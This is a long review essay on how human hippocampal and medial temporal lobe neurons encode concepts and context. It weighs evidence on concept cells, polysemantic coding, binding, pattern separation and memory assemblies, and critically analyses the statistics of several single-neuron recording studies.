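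Yan and Hayden go further and argue that each neuron responds to several unrelated meanings. They call such neurons polysemantic, a term from research on artificial networks. In one analysis, they divided the population's activity into 13 components and looked at the words that activated each one most strongly. These words were more similar in meaning than randomly chosen words for only one component. They were about as similar for eight components and less similar for the other four. Many individual neurons also responded most strongly to sets of words that varied more in meaning than expected by chance.

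These results don't fit the idea that each neuron has one narrow semantic tuning curve, but the evidence that neurons have several separate peaks is weaker than it may appear. The researchers used a linear model to predict each neuron's response to 50,000 nouns, most of which the patients never heard in the stories, and looked for clusters of strong responses on a two-dimensional map. A linear model can only predict that firing rises steadily in one direction through the embedding space. Words far along that direction can come from several topics, which the map may place far apart. The map could therefore show several peaks even for a neuron that follows a single direction, though this doesn't explain why the preferred words were more varied than chance.

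The comparison with concept cells has a similar limitation. Yan and Hayden simulated populations of concept cells with sparseness between 0.2% and 1%, following Waydo and colleagues. The distances between the simulated responses barely correlated with the distances in GPT-2. But any model that assigns each concept an unrelated set of cells will give this result, whatever the sparseness, because its patterns for "dog" and "wolf" will be no more alike than those for "dog" and "teapot". Real concept cells often respond to related things, and Cao and colleagues, among others, have found responses that vary with similarity. The simulation rules out a code that ignores similarity, but not one made up of sparse, graded concept cells.

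Yan and Hayden suggest that the hippocampus uses a range of codes, and that pictures without context favour dedicated neurons while natural speech favours polysemantic ones. They don't claim to have refuted concept cells. *Attention is all you need (in the brain)* describes how responses to a word also change with the words before it. Averaging over a whole story may therefore make a neuron look less selective than it is at any one moment.

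The speed of speech could have the same effect. If MTL neurons respond to words as slowly as they do to pictures, a neuron's response to one word will overlap with its response to the next. Also, few of the nouns in a story are likely to refer to people or places that matter to the patient, so an Aniston neuron would probably have responded rarely during these recordings.

### Does the brain use the signal?

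A decoder shows that information is present in the recorded activity, but the rest of the brain may not use it. Activity in the retina, for example, contains enough information to identify a face, because everything a person sees passes through it. Nobody concludes from this that the retina recognises faces, because extracting the identity takes a great deal of further processing.

Linear decoders make this objection less serious, because they do little processing of their own. A neuron also combines signals from many others, through connections of different strengths, so it could in principle do something similar. But researchers set a decoder's weights using thousands of labelled examples, and they don't know whether any neuron has connections with the right strengths. In the pooled experiments, no neuron could have received input from all the recorded cells, because those cells were in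 different people's brains.

Recordings from unconscious patients show how much information neurons can carry without leaving a memory the patients can report. Katlowitz, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Learning and language in the unconscious human hippocampus*, studied hippocampal neurons during epilepsy surgery. Particle.news' *Under Anesthesia, the Human Hippocampus Parses Language and Anticipates Words* reports that in seven patients under the anaesthetic propofol, these neurons encoded parts of speech and word meaning about as well as in awake people. The patients later reported no memory of what had happened, though the signals may still have had some unconscious use.

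The same objection applies to concept cells. A neuron that fires for Halle Berry lets a researcher tell when her picture is on screen, but that alone doesn't show that other neurons use the signal. A strong response from a few cells is easier to read, since a receiving neuron would need far fewer connections. To show that the brain uses either kind of signal, researchers would need to link it to behaviour, for example by testing whether the decoder makes mistakes when the patient does. The film experiment couldn't do this because the researchers didn't monitor where patients were looking or whether they were paying attention.

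Defenders of concept cells can also argue that many unresponsive neurons are concept cells whose preferred concept never appeared. Magyar and Collins estimate that most hippocampal neurons respond to only about one picture in a thousand, so a typical session would miss nearly all of their preferred concepts. If tuning is graded, such a neuron might fire slightly more for things distantly related to its concept, as a neuron for the patient's sister might when any young woman is on screen. This would explain why the Bonn recordings in *Representation of abstract semantic knowledge in populations of human single neurons* contained information about categories even without the responsive units.

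On this view, a decoder picks up the weak outer parts of many concept cells' tuning curves. On the population view, the same neurons respond only weakly to any concept. Results from a fixed set of pictures or a single film are compatible with both views.

A closed-loop experiment could distinguish the two explanations. Karkowski and colleagues' program starts from a picture that has already drawn a clear response. These neurons don't provide one, but the program could start from a weak preference instead. If a neuron fires slightly more for young women, the program could show pictures of the patient's friends and relatives, then concentrate on whoever raises its firing most. A sudden strong response to one person would suggest a concept cell that earlier sessions had missed. If the neuron responded only weakly to hundreds of well-chosen pictures but still improved a decoder, the population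 view would become much more likely.

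## Are a concept and its context carried by separate neurons?

Someone who remembers dinner with a friend usually also remembers where they ate. The brain must store the friend (the concept) together with the restaurant (the context), and keep that dinner distinct from other dinners with the same friend. It could use neurons that fire only for that friend in that restaurant, or it could use some neurons for the friend and others for the restaurant, and link the two groups.

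### Conjunctive, modular and factorised codes

Suppose an experiment shows each of four pictures after each of five questions about them, giving 20 combinations of picture and question. In a conjunctive code, each combination has its own unit, so the code needs at least 20 units. One unit might fire only for a picture of a biscuit shown after the question "Bigger?"

In a modular code, some units represent only the picture and others only the question, so 4 + 5 = 9 units are enough. With 1,000 people in 1,000 places, a modular code needs 2,000 units, while a conjunctive code needs a million. Modular codes also make it easier to generalise. A neuron that receives input from the biscuit unit can learn something about biscuits after one question and apply it after the other four. With conjunctive units, it would have to learn the same thing separately for each question.

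A factorised code has this second advantage even without separate neurons. The picture changes the population's activity along one direction and the question changes it along another, but a single neuron may respond to both. The table shows the spike counts of two such neurons.

| Picture | Question | Neuron A | Neuron B | A + B | A − B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Train | Bigger? | 5 | 5 | 10 | 0 |
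| Biscuit | Bigger? | 7 | 7 | 14 | 0 |
| Train | Older? | 7 | 3 | 10 | 4 |
| Biscuit | Older? | 9 | 5 | 14 | 4 |

The sum depends only on the picture and the difference only on the question, so a linear decoder can read both the picture and the question perfectly. It couldn't do this from neuron A alone, because seven spikes could mean a biscuit after "Bigger?" or a train after "Older?". All modular codes are factorised, but this example shows that a factorised code need not be modular.

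To test for a factorised code, researchers train a decoder to tell apart pictures shown after one question, then test it on pictures shown after another. The decoder fails if the units are purely conjunctive, because the units it learned to use are silent in the test. It succeeds if the code is either modular or factorised, so researchers must examine the responses of individual neurons to tell those two apart.

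Researchers usually sort neurons with an analysis of variance. A neuron has a main effect of picture if its average firing across all questions differs between pictures, and a main effect of question if its average firing across all pictures differs between questions. It has an interaction if the difference between pictures depends on the question. Neuron A has two main effects but no interaction, because a biscuit always adds two spikes and "Older?" always adds two more.

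A conjunctive neuron shows an interaction between picture and question, but it can also show main effects. If it fires ten spikes for one of the 20 combinations and one spike for each of the others, the strong response also raises the averages for that picture and that question. The interaction then accounts for 63% of the variation between combinations, and the main effects for the other 37%.

### The binding problem

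When two pairs are active at once, the firing of modular units doesn't show which concept goes with which context. If someone has to remember that the biscuit goes with "Bigger?" and the train with "Older?", all four units fire. The same four would fire if the pairs were the other way round. Neuroscientists call this the binding problem. Conjunctive units avoid it because each pair has its own unit.

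Modular units could also avoid it by taking turns, with the units for one pair firing together before the units for the other. For long-term storage, the brain could strengthen the connections between units that fire together, so that later activating the biscuit unit also activates the "Bigger?" unit.

But links between pairs of units aren't always enough. Suppose someone has coffee with Ana in a café, tea with Ana in a park, tea with Ben in the café and coffee with Ben in the park. The units for Ana and the café are then each linked to the units for both coffee and tea. Thinking of Ana in the café activates both drink units equally, although only coffee is correct. One conjunctive unit for each of the four meetings would solve the problem. A brain that mostly uses separate neurons for people and places might therefore still need some conjunctive neurons for memories that share many parts.

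### One person in two stories

In *Lack of context modulation in human single neuron responses*, Rey, Panagiotaropoulos and colleagues (2025) tested whether a neuron's response to a person changes with the story the person appears in. They chose two people or places that had activated different neurons during screening and wrote two short stories about each. In one story, the narrator visits the Iguazu waterfalls, runs into Jackie Chan and receives a compliment on a shirt. Nine patients followed the stories as sequences of pictures, usually with a computer voice reading the text. They then saw each story's opening picture and had to recall the rest aloud. They repeated this 10 to 15 times.

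Of 737 units in the hippocampus and amygdala, 33 responded more to one of the two people or places. For 32 of them (97%), the response did not differ significantly between the two stories. The one exception could easily be a false positive, since 33 tests at the 1% level have a 28% chance of producing at least one. That neuron showed no significant difference when the patient recalled the stories.

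The researchers could analyse 22 of the 33 units during recall, and none responded differently depending on the story. The patients had seen the same photograph in both stories while learning them, so recall was a useful further test because they named the person without seeing a picture. However, only 16 of the 22 units still distinguished the two people during recall, so some had little response that the story could have changed.

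Rey and colleagues also ran equivalence tests, which can provide positive evidence that responses are similar. The responses to the two stories passed in at least 95% of cases. A decoder that used every recorded unit identified the person 84% of the time during learning, but the story only 46% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

None of the other 704 units showed a significant difference between stories, although 704 tests at the 1% level should produce about seven false positives. The chance of getting none is less than 1 in 1,000 if the tests are independent. The test was probably stricter than its stated level, perhaps because some units fired too rarely to reach significance, so it may have missed real differences.

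The experiment gives stronger evidence that context leaves the response to a person unchanged than about where the context is stored. The analysis covered the moments when the patient saw or named the person, after the picture of the place had gone. The researchers propose that the neurons for the person and the place fire together. If the electrodes had recorded both groups, and the groups had fired together at those moments, the decoder should have been able to identify the story. The electrodes recorded only about 35 units per session, so they may have missed the neurons for the places.

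### Pictures and questions

In *Distinct neuronal populations in the human brain combine content and context*, Bausch, Niediek and colleagues (2026) looked for neurons that represent the context itself. Their experiment in Bonn used four pictures and five questions. Each trial began with a question, such as which of two things was bigger, which one the patient had last seen in real life, or which picture was brighter. The patient then saw two pictures, one after the other, and chose between them. Each of the 20 combinations of picture and question appeared 30 times over 300 trials.

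The researchers recorded 3,109 units from all four parts of the MTL in 16 patients. They counted an effect only if it had less than a 1 in 1,000 probability of arising by chance, so each type of effect should have produced about three false positives.

| Significant effects | Units |
|---|---|
| Picture only | 511 |
| Question only | 119 |
| Picture and question, without an interaction | 55 |
| Interaction, with or without main effects | 50 |

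597 units had a main effect of picture, 200 had a main effect of question, and 73 had both. One neuron fired for a biscuit whatever the question was. Another fired for all four pictures, but only after the question "Older?". A third fired for a train only when the patient had to judge brightness.

Bausch and colleagues describe the picture and question populations as "largely separate" because 88% of the picture units showed no effect of question. But the overlap would be small even if the two kinds of response were independent. Of the 3,109 units, 597 responded to pictures and 200 to the question, so about 597 × 200 / 3,109 = 38 would be expected to do both by chance. The researchers found 73, nearly twice as many. In the hippocampus they found 37, compared with about 16 expected by chance.

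If separate neurons carried the picture and the question, the two populations should overlap less than chance predicts, but they overlap more. Some of the excess may come from multi-units that combine a picture neuron with a question neuron. Both effects may also be easier to detect in neurons that fire more often. But even if these two factors explained the whole excess, the overlap would still be about what chance predicts. The counts are therefore good evidence that many neurons respond to a picture regardless of the question, but not that the brain reserves separate groups of neurons for pictures and questions.

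The experiment gives stronger evidence against a mainly conjunctive code. The average effect size across all units, including those below the threshold, was 0.114 for pictures, 0.059 for questions and 0.036 for interactions, compared with 0.034 in shuffled data. If many units had weak conjunctive responses, the interaction effect should have been clearly larger than the effect in shuffled data.

Even so, the ratio of 597 picture units to 50 with interactions is misleading, because the researchers had chosen the pictures because they activated neurons. If responses were as sparse as Waydo and colleagues estimated, four random pictures would activate only about 67 of the 3,109 units. Showing each picture 150 times also made weak responses easier to detect. The researchers had no similar way to screen for combinations of picture and context. A neuron that fires for a train only when the patient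 is judging brightness would probably have stayed silent during screening, so the train picture would have been less likely to enter the experiment.

Bausch and colleagues argue that this selection did not create the apparent independence from context, because responses carried over from the screening to the main task. This carryover is good evidence that the selected responses were stable, but it doesn't show how many context-dependent responses the screening missed.

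Their decoders support a factorised code. Using 151 picture units pooled across sessions, a decoder identified the picture 99.5% of the time, and was equally accurate after questions it had not been trained on. A decoder using 151 question units identified the question 87% of the time (chance was 20%), but 76% of the time for pictures it had not been trained on. Some information about the question may therefore have depended on the picture, although the question decoder also had less data to learn from. When it could use only neurons recorded in the same session, its accuracy for individual questions was 23% to 30%.

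"Context" here means a task, not a time or a place. The question tells patients what to pay attention to, so a "question neuron" might reflect attention to brightness or price. Bausch and colleagues point out that these neurons distinguished between the questions before any picture appeared, and that similar activity returned while the pictures were shown. They agree that researchers still need to test other kinds of context, such as a background unrelated to the task.

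A question can also affect concept cells. An earlier paper from the group, *Concept neurons in the human medial temporal lobe flexibly represent abstract relations*, used a similar task and examined neurons whose preferred concept was part of the comparison but not on screen. These neurons became active again when the question concerned the meaning of the pictures, but not when it was "Brighter?". In the 2026 experiment, activity for the first picture returned while the second was shown after all five questions, including "Brighter?". The results may differ because the later analysis used a decoder on all picture neurons rather than only the firing rates of concept cells.

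### A lag of 40 milliseconds

Bausch and colleagues also investigated how separate neurons might become linked. They found that when a picture neuron in the entorhinal cortex fired, a question neuron in the hippocampus on the same side tended to fire about 40 milliseconds later. They did not find this pattern for other hippocampal neurons or in the opposite direction. It was absent before the experiment and present afterwards.

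This would fit a learning rule called spike-timing-dependent plasticity, in which a connection grows stronger when the sending neuron repeatedly fires just before the receiving one. But the result comes from only 40 pairs of neurons, recorded in six sessions with four patients. Three of the sessions, from two patients, showed a significant effect when analyzed individually. The recordings before and after the experiment averaged just 49 seconds each. A third group of neurons that sends signals to both regions could also produce the lag without a direct connection between the two regions.

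It is also unclear what the neurons would have learned, since every picture appeared equally often with every question. Bausch and colleagues suggest that picture neurons develop stronger connections to several question neurons, and that the current question makes one of those question neurons easier to activate. As this predicts, the link was stronger after the question that a hippocampal neuron preferred. They propose a direct test that would pair each picture with only some of the questions. The link should then grow only between neurons whose picture and question had appeared together.

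The same question applied to both pictures in a trial, so the patient never had to remember which question went with which picture. The task therefore didn't pose the binding problem. It could be solved just by having the neurons for the question and the pictures active together.

### Locations and hidden rules

In *Concept and location neurons in the human brain*, Mackay, Reber and colleagues (2024) did require patients to remember several picture-location pairs without confusing them. Thirteen patients learned where pictures appeared in a 3 × 3 grid, counted backwards for 15 seconds, and then tapped the square where each picture had been. The pictures changed places from one round to the next.

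The researchers recorded 3,681 units and found neurons that responded to particular pictures in every region. But only the parahippocampal cortex had more location neurons than shuffled data would produce, with about 9% of its 602 units responding to at least one square. Only a small fraction of neurons responded to both a picture and a location, and excluding them hardly changed the main results.

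Part of this separation is therefore anatomical, which an overall count of overlapping neurons can't show. The location neurons also fired more for their preferred squares during recall, when the picture appeared below an empty grid. This suggests they represented more than an image's position on the screen, though patients were about to tap the square and may have been looking at it. Mackay and colleagues don't report looking for neurons that responded only to one picture in one square. Such neurons would have had little time to develop because the pairs kept changing.

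A code can become factorised through learning. Courellis, Minxha and colleagues (2024), in *Abstract representations emerge in human hippocampal neurons during inference*, recorded neurons in patients who had to discover a variable that never appeared on the screen. Hippocampal activity represented the hidden variable and the visible ones along separate directions only after patients learned to make the right inferences. The result was similar whether patients learned by trial and error or from verbal instructions.

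This pattern describes the whole population and doesn't require separate neurons. In *Shared striatal neurons exhibit context-specific dynamics for internally and externally driven actions*, for example, researchers decoded both an animal's movement and its context (whether it moved in response to a cue or at its own pace). The movement signal looked similar in both contexts, even though the neurons most useful for decoding movement were neither especially good nor especially bad for decoding context.

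### Neurons for a single episode

The clearest challenge in people to the idea that separate neurons carry a concept and its context comes from *Hippocampal neurons code individual episodic memories in humans* (Kolibius, Roux and colleagues, 2023). Patients saw a picture of an animal with two other pictures, such as a famous face and a place, and imagined a story connecting them. Later they saw the animal again and tried to remember the other two. They learned and recalled each combination only once.

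The researchers looked for neurons that fired unusually strongly during both the learning and the recall of the same episode. Of 585 hippocampal neurons, 136 did so, most of them for just one episode. The researchers call these episode-specific neurons and think they work as an index, a conjunctive code that points to the parts of a memory stored elsewhere in the brain.

The animal appeared in both phases, so a concept cell for that animal could produce the same result. Kolibius and colleagues therefore excluded neurons that fired more in the first second after the animal appeared during learning. In a second experiment with simpler pairs of pictures, they also showed every picture six more times after the memory task to find ordinary picture responses. After they excluded neurons with these responses, 38 of 216 neurons still qualified, and 36 qualified when they defined a picture response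 much more broadly.

The researchers tested each neuron on every remembered episode without correcting for the number of tests, so many would qualify by chance, and the 23% and 18% are not estimates of how common such neurons are. The researchers instead compared both totals with those from shuffled data and found them significantly higher. When they kept only clean single units, the second experiment fell just short of significance (p = 0.07).

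Arruda and Quian Quiroga object that one learning trial and one recall trial can't show that a neuron responds reliably. They also argue that patients may have thought of the same concept in both trials. Showing the pictures again can't rule this out, because the patients invented the stories. If someone imagined their sister riding the horse in the picture, a concept cell for the sister could fire during learning and recall but not when the horse appeared later without the story.

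Kolibius and colleagues defend using a single trial because people remember events they experienced only once, and each act of recall can change a memory. This is a fair objection to the story experiment by Rey and colleagues, in which patients learned and recalled each story at least ten times. By then, the stories may have resembled familiar facts more than memories of single events. But Rey and colleagues, unlike Kolibius and colleagues, tested two memories that involved the same person. An index neuron should fire for only one of them.

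Another result weakens the link with memory. The researchers found no significant number of episode-specific neurons for forgotten episodes, but patients forgot fewer episodes than they remembered, and the difference between the two disappeared once the researchers accounted for this. Patients may have recalled the story without the right pictures, as Kolibius and colleagues suggest, or the firing may not have been enough for recall.

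### The dispute over pattern separation

The argument about episode-specific neurons is part of a wider one about pattern separation, which turns similar inputs into patterns of activity that barely overlap. If two dinners with the same friend activated mostly different neurons in the hippocampus, the brain would be less likely to confuse the dinners. Many researchers think pattern separation happens mainly in the dentate gyrus, a part of the hippocampus with a very large number of sparsely active neurons.

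Much of the evidence comes from rodents. Their hippocampus contains place cells, which fire when the animal is in a particular location. Many hippocampal neurons change their firing when the environment or the task changes, so their activity depends on a combination of conditions.

Quian Quiroga (2020) argued in *No Pattern Separation in the Human Hippocampus* that human memory may work differently. In this account, two dinners with a friend activate the same neurons for the friend, and different neurons for the two restaurants distinguish the memories. Rey and colleagues suggest that human memory may differ because language makes the human hippocampus respond to meanings detached from any particular situation.

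No experiment has yet compared the species fairly, because rodents usually move through physical spaces while patients lie in bed and look at pictures. Human neurons are not always stable across tasks either. Donoghue, Cao and colleagues (2023) reported in *Single neurons in the human medial temporal lobe flexibly shift representations* that neurons changed what they represented between a spatial task and a memory task.

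Brain scans also suggest that pattern separation occurs in people. *Decoding overlapping memories in the medial temporal lobes using high-resolution fMRI* found that four episodes with many shared elements produced distinguishable patterns in the hippocampus. Rey and colleagues reasonably reply that a scan measures the combined activity of many neurons, so it can't show whether each episode has its own conjunctive neurons or a different mixture of neurons for people and places.

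Results with similar pictures are harder to explain this way. The brain's response usually weakens when a picture repeats. *Extra-hippocampal contributions to pattern separation* describes an experiment in which activity in a region that includes the dentate gyrus weakened for exact repeats but not for new pictures that closely resembled earlier ones. A concept cell for apples should respond to pictures of two different apples, so something else must distinguish them.

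Recordings of single neurons now support the same conclusion. *Cellular code for mnemonic pattern separation in the human hippocampus* (Kurilenko, Mosher and colleagues, 2026) reports on 3,506 neurons recorded while 97 patients tried to tell pictures they had seen before from new ones, some of which were very similar to the old ones. Some neurons responded differently to old pictures and to similar new ones that patients wrongly thought they had seen. The patients gave the same answer in both cases, so these neurons carried information that the answers did not. When the researchers left these neurons out of the analysis, hippocampal activity no longer changed gradually with the strength of the memory.

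This is evidence that the human hippocampus does some pattern separation, but it doesn't contradict the findings on concept cells. A neuron that helps to distinguish an old photograph from a similar new one may not help to distinguish two dinners with the same friend. *Two kinds of memory signals in neurons of the human hippocampus* argues that concept cells store factual knowledge and other neurons store events. In its experiment, some neurons responded differently when a particular word appeared for the second time, whereas a concept cell for the word should respond both times. The paper adds that patients in the usual experiments on concept cells aren't asked to remember when or where they saw something. Patients in the later story experiment were asked for the place, but the experiment still found no conjunctive neurons.

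Researchers can't tell where in the hippocampus a microwire ends, so even in that experiment they may rarely have recorded from the dentate gyrus, and they could easily have missed neurons there that fire for very few things. The recordings show that many human MTL neurons respond to a person regardless of context, but they don't rule out other neurons that separate similar memories.

### Words in context

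In speech, context changes several times a second. A person who hears "bank" needs the surrounding words to know whether it has to do with a river or with money. *Attention is all you need (in the brain)* proposes that the hippocampal response to a word is a weighted sum of its own standard response and the standard responses to the words that give it context:

response = standard response to this word + *a*₁ × response to word 1 + *a*₂ × response to word 2 + …

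Researchers recorded hippocampal neurons while patients listened to podcasts. According to a review in *Open reviews* (2026), the neurons' activity for each word shifted with the words before it, and the size of the shift corresponded to a large language model's attention weights. These weights determine how much each earlier word contributes to the model's representation of the current one.

This conflicts with the idea that a neuron's response to a concept never depends on context, but it doesn't require conjunctive neurons. If the responses to words add up, a decoder may still be able to read the current word and the earlier ones separately, as with neurons A and B. The code becomes more conjunctive if the weights depend on which words appear together.

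Slow responses to successive words may have overlapped in the recordings by Yan and Hayden, which could have produced part of the effect. This spillover should be strongest for the most recent words. If attention weights are also largest for recent words, the spillover could resemble them, so a good test would compare earlier words that are equally far back but have different weights.

A neuron that responds consistently to a concept can respond to a word in some contexts and not others, because what the word refers to can change. In *Pronouns reactivate conceptual representations in human hippocampal neurons* (2024), patients read text while researchers recorded neurons that responded to particular nouns. The neurons fired again when a later pronoun referred to the same noun. Such a neuron might fire for "she" in one sentence but not in another where "she" refers to someone else.

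## What do concept cells do in memory?

Because concept cells fire late and lie in the MTL, many researchers think they are the building blocks of episodic memory, the memory of events a person has lived through. Semantic memory, by contrast, is general knowledge, such as the fact that Paris is the capital of France.

Arruda and Quian Quiroga describe concept cells as a coarse scaffold for memories of events. The cells for a friend and a café could record that the friend was in the café, but not the colour of the friend's coat. In this account, the cortex stores such details and the concept cells point to them. Rey and colleagues found that the cells respond to a person in much the same way whatever the story, so the memory of a particular meeting has to lie in how the cells for its parts are linked.

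These links can connect things from different categories. Arruda and Quian Quiroga show a hippocampal neuron that responded to an aeroplane and to the actor Leslie Nielsen, who starred in the film *Airplane!*. They note that it is impossible to tell whether the neuron reflected a memory of watching the film or only the knowledge that he was in it.

### Assemblies that share neurons

The neurons that fire for one concept form its assembly. In their 2014 review of the recordings, Rey and colleagues suggest that a picture or a name activates part of an assembly, and that connections within the assembly then activate the rest, a process called pattern completion.

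The theory is that the brain stores an association between two concepts through neurons that their assemblies share. Suppose a friend and a café are each represented by 200 neurons, 8 of which belong to both assemblies. Seeing the friend activates the friend's neurons, including the 8 shared ones, and so slightly activates the café's assembly. Other input, such as a question about where the friends met, could then be enough to bring the café to mind.

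The brain could also keep the assemblies separate and strengthen the connections between them, as in the "event engrams" that the 2017 review *Plasticity of hippocampal memories in humans* describes. A picture of the café might then make the friend's neurons fire, but only after the café's neurons had fired. If the assemblies share neurons, the shared ones should respond to both pictures equally fast.

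### Learning that a person was at a place

In *Rapid Encoding of New Memories by Individual Neurons in the Human Brain*, Ison, Quian Quiroga and Fried (2015) looked for such changes in 14 patients. After a screening session, they paired pictures that had activated a neuron with pictures that hadn't. Each pair consisted of a person or animal and a landmark. They then made composite pictures that showed the person or animal at the landmark.

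Patients first saw each picture alone six times. Then, over about 15 rounds, they saw both the combined and the single pictures and had to pick the landmark where each person had been. Afterwards they named the person who belonged at each landmark, and finally they saw all the single pictures again. They learned half of the pairs in two rounds or fewer.

One hippocampal unit initially fired 13.1 spikes per second for a member of the patient's family and 3.6 for the Eiffel Tower, about the same as its baseline. The patient learned to associate the two after seeing the relative at the tower once. After that, the unit fired an average of 7.6 spikes per second for the tower alone, while its average response to the other landmarks fell from 5.3 to 3.8.

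Of 613 units, 51 responded to a person or landmark before learning, and 21 of these (41%) also began to respond to the picture paired with it. Repetition can't explain this, because the unpaired pictures appeared just as often. Across all the responsive units, firing rose significantly only for the paired picture.

The 41% figure is less certain than the effect itself. A unit counted only if it showed no significant response to the paired picture before learning and a significant one afterwards. But the first test used about six showings and the second many more (27 for the Eiffel Tower), so a unit that responded weakly all along could fail the first test and pass the second. Ison and colleagues also required firing to rise more than it did for the other pictures, which makes this error less likely, but six showings still give a noisy baseline.

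The first and last tasks were identical, so comparing them is a cleaner test. Across all responsive units, the increase for the paired picture was not significant (p = 0.14). The increase was significant for the 21 units, but the researchers had selected those units because their firing had increased.

In 13 of the 21 units, the new response was about as fast as the old one, which suggests that the neuron had joined the second assembly. In the other eight it was slower, as if the picture had reminded the patient of what it had been paired with. The experiment therefore found signs of both mechanisms, although a test on so few spikes could easily miss a small delay.

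### Associations from ordinary life

If shared neurons store associations, they should also link things that patients associated long before the experiment. In *Long-term coding of personal and universal associations underlying the memory web*, De Falco, Ison and colleagues (2016) examined 261 units that had each responded to more than one picture, recorded from 49 patients. Twelve of the patients rated how closely some of the pictures were related. For the full set, the researchers estimated relatedness with a search engine, comparing how many web pages mentioned both things with how many mentioned each one.

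By either measure, pairs of things that activated the same single unit were more closely associated than other pairs. One neuron responded to three of the patient's relatives and to two celebrities whom the patient connected with one of those relatives. It didn't respond to every relative in the pictures, so "family" would be a poor description of what it represented.

The result held when De Falco and colleagues compared only equally famous things, or only things from the same category. Three measures of visual similarity didn't explain it either, but these compared the images in simple ways and couldn't rule out the more complex features that Cao and colleagues study. The result also can't distinguish learned association from graded tuning to meaning, because closely associated things often have similar meanings.

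De Falco and colleagues also estimated how many neurons two assemblies share. They found that about 4% of the neurons that respond to one thing also respond to a second if the two are closely associated, and about 1% do if the two are weakly associated.

The 1% overlap needn't reflect any association, because some neurons respond to many more things than others. In the two-group model by Magyar and Collins, about two thirds of hippocampal responses come from neurons that respond to 2.6% of pictures, and the rest come from neurons that respond to 0.1%. In this model, a neuron that has responded to one picture has a chance of about 1.8% (0.66 × 2.6% + 0.34 × 0.1%) of responding to a second, unrelated one. Association therefore seems to raise the overlap two- to fourfold. The increase would look twentyfold if every neuron were assumed to respond to 0.2% of things, because unrelated assemblies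 would then share only 0.2% of their neurons.

This 4% is also far below the 41% of units that picked up a new association within minutes. De Falco and colleagues suggest that most new links fade and only a few become permanent. That is plausible, but the studies also counted responses differently. Ison and colleagues counted a response if it differed from baseline at the 5% significance level and the unit fired at least two spikes per second, whereas De Falco and colleagues required five standard deviations above baseline. Nobody has followed the same neurons for weeks after learning to see how many links survive.

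### How much can two assemblies share?

If the friend and the café shared nearly all their neurons, a person could not think of one without the other. Gastaldi, Schwalger and colleagues (2021), in *When shared concept cells support associations*, used a simulated network to work out how many neurons two concepts can share before this happens. The neurons that represent a concept form an assembly and excite one another, so once enough of them are active, the whole assembly switches on and stays on.

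Suppose a network has *N* neurons, each assembly contains a fraction *γ* of them, and any two assemblies share a fraction *c* of their neurons. Each assembly then has *γN* neurons, and two assemblies share *γcN*. By chance alone, they would share *γ*²*N* on average. With 100,000 neurons and *γ* = 0.2%, an assembly has 200 neurons. Two unrelated assemblies share 0.4 neurons on average, while two with *c* = 4% share 8.

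Now suppose that only the friend's assembly is active. A neuron that belongs only to the café's assembly gets excitation from the shared neurons, roughly a fraction *c* of what it would get if the café's whole assembly were active. If this is enough to make it fire, the other café neurons will fire too, and the friend will always bring the café to mind. Let *θ* be the input a neuron needs to fire, as a fraction of the input from its own full assembly. Gastaldi and colleagues show that the largest overlap at which the two concepts remain separate is at most

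*c*ₘₐₓ ≤ *γ* + (1 − *γ*)*θ*

With *θ* = 0.25, the limit is about 25%. It falls to 22% in their simulations, where neurons switch on less abruptly.

This version of the network can also recall two unrelated concepts together, so joint recall doesn't require shared neurons here. Gastaldi and colleagues then added inhibition, which makes assemblies compete. With one strength of inhibition and a different firing threshold, two concepts could be active together only if they shared about 5% of their neurons, and they merged when they shared 50%. With weaker inhibition, two concepts could be active together with only the overlap expected by chance.

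The lower limit is close to the 4% that De Falco and colleagues measured, but this is weak support for the theory because the limit depends on settings that nobody has measured in the human hippocampus. *Formation and retrieval of cell assemblies* describes a later, more realistic model of the mouse hippocampus. That model also uses an overlap of 5%, but the figure comes from Gastaldi and colleagues' work.

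The 41% from the learning experiment is harder to reconcile with the model. If 41% of the neurons for a relative became full members of the Eiffel Tower's assembly, the two concepts would merge in the version without inhibition. Counting only the 13 units with equally fast responses lowers the figure to 25%, still above that version's 22% limit. Yet the patients obviously didn't confuse their relatives with monuments. The new responses may be too weak to count as full membership, the 41% may be too high, or the real limit may be higher. Gastaldi and colleagues conclude that the brain must have some way to keep concepts from merging during learning.

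The model also partly solves the binding problem. Suppose someone associates a friend with one person in Barcelona and another in Pisa. In a simulation, activating Barcelona along with the friend biased the network towards the Barcelona companion. This works because Barcelona shares neurons with only one of the two companions. It wouldn't work for the four meetings with Ana and Ben, where the café is linked to both coffee and tea.

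### Thinking of something that isn't there

If concept cells are part of a memory, they should fire when someone recalls a concept without seeing it. Niediek, Reber and colleagues tested this in 17 patients (*Episodic memory consolidation by reactivation of human concept neurons during sleep*, 2026). They wrote each patient a story around 6 to 12 pictures that had activated neurons that morning. In the evening the patient learned the story and told it from memory six times, then once more the next morning.

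Of 1,415 units, 314 responded to exactly one picture, including the 86 that also responded to the written name. In the hippocampus and amygdala, these units fired more just before patients recalled the unit's preferred concept than just before they recalled another. Units in the parahippocampal cortex showed no such difference.

The researchers measured firing in the five seconds before each picture appeared as feedback. The picture appeared as soon as the patient named the concept, so those five seconds included the patient saying the name aloud. Hearing their own voice could account for some of the firing, but in one published example the firing began to rise several seconds before the picture appeared.

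A task can also bring a concept back to mind. *Concept neurons in the human medial temporal lobe flexibly represent abstract relations* describes 61 concept cells from 12 patients who compared two pictures shown one after the other. One cell responded to a picture of a tie. If the tie came first and a strawberry second, the cell fired again while the strawberry was shown, about 400 milliseconds later than it would have fired for the tie itself. 33 of the 61 cells behaved like this.

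They stopped doing so when patients saw the same kind of sequence but only had to count red crosses on the screen. In another version, the question named the tie and the patient had to compare it with both pictures that followed. Between a quarter and a third of the cells fired during both pictures, although the tie never appeared.

The paper's title says these cells represent relations between concepts, which is a stronger claim than most of this evidence supports. The tie cell fired during the second picture whether the question was about size or price, so its firing shows that the patient was thinking of the tie but doesn't show how the tie compared with the strawberry. The timing of spikes in pairs of concept cells did depend on which concept came first, but that reflects the order of the pictures rather than the answer.

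Pronouns can also reactivate concept cells, as *Pronouns reactivate conceptual representations in human hippocampal neurons* showed with recordings of 307 hippocampal units. For example, when patients read that Shrek and Fiona went to a restaurant and then that "he" ordered a drink, a Shrek neuron fired again at "he". According to ScienceAlert's *Pronouns are closely linked to names in our brains, study finds*, the neuron didn't respond to "he" unless the first sentence mentioned Shrek, so it wasn't responding to the word itself.

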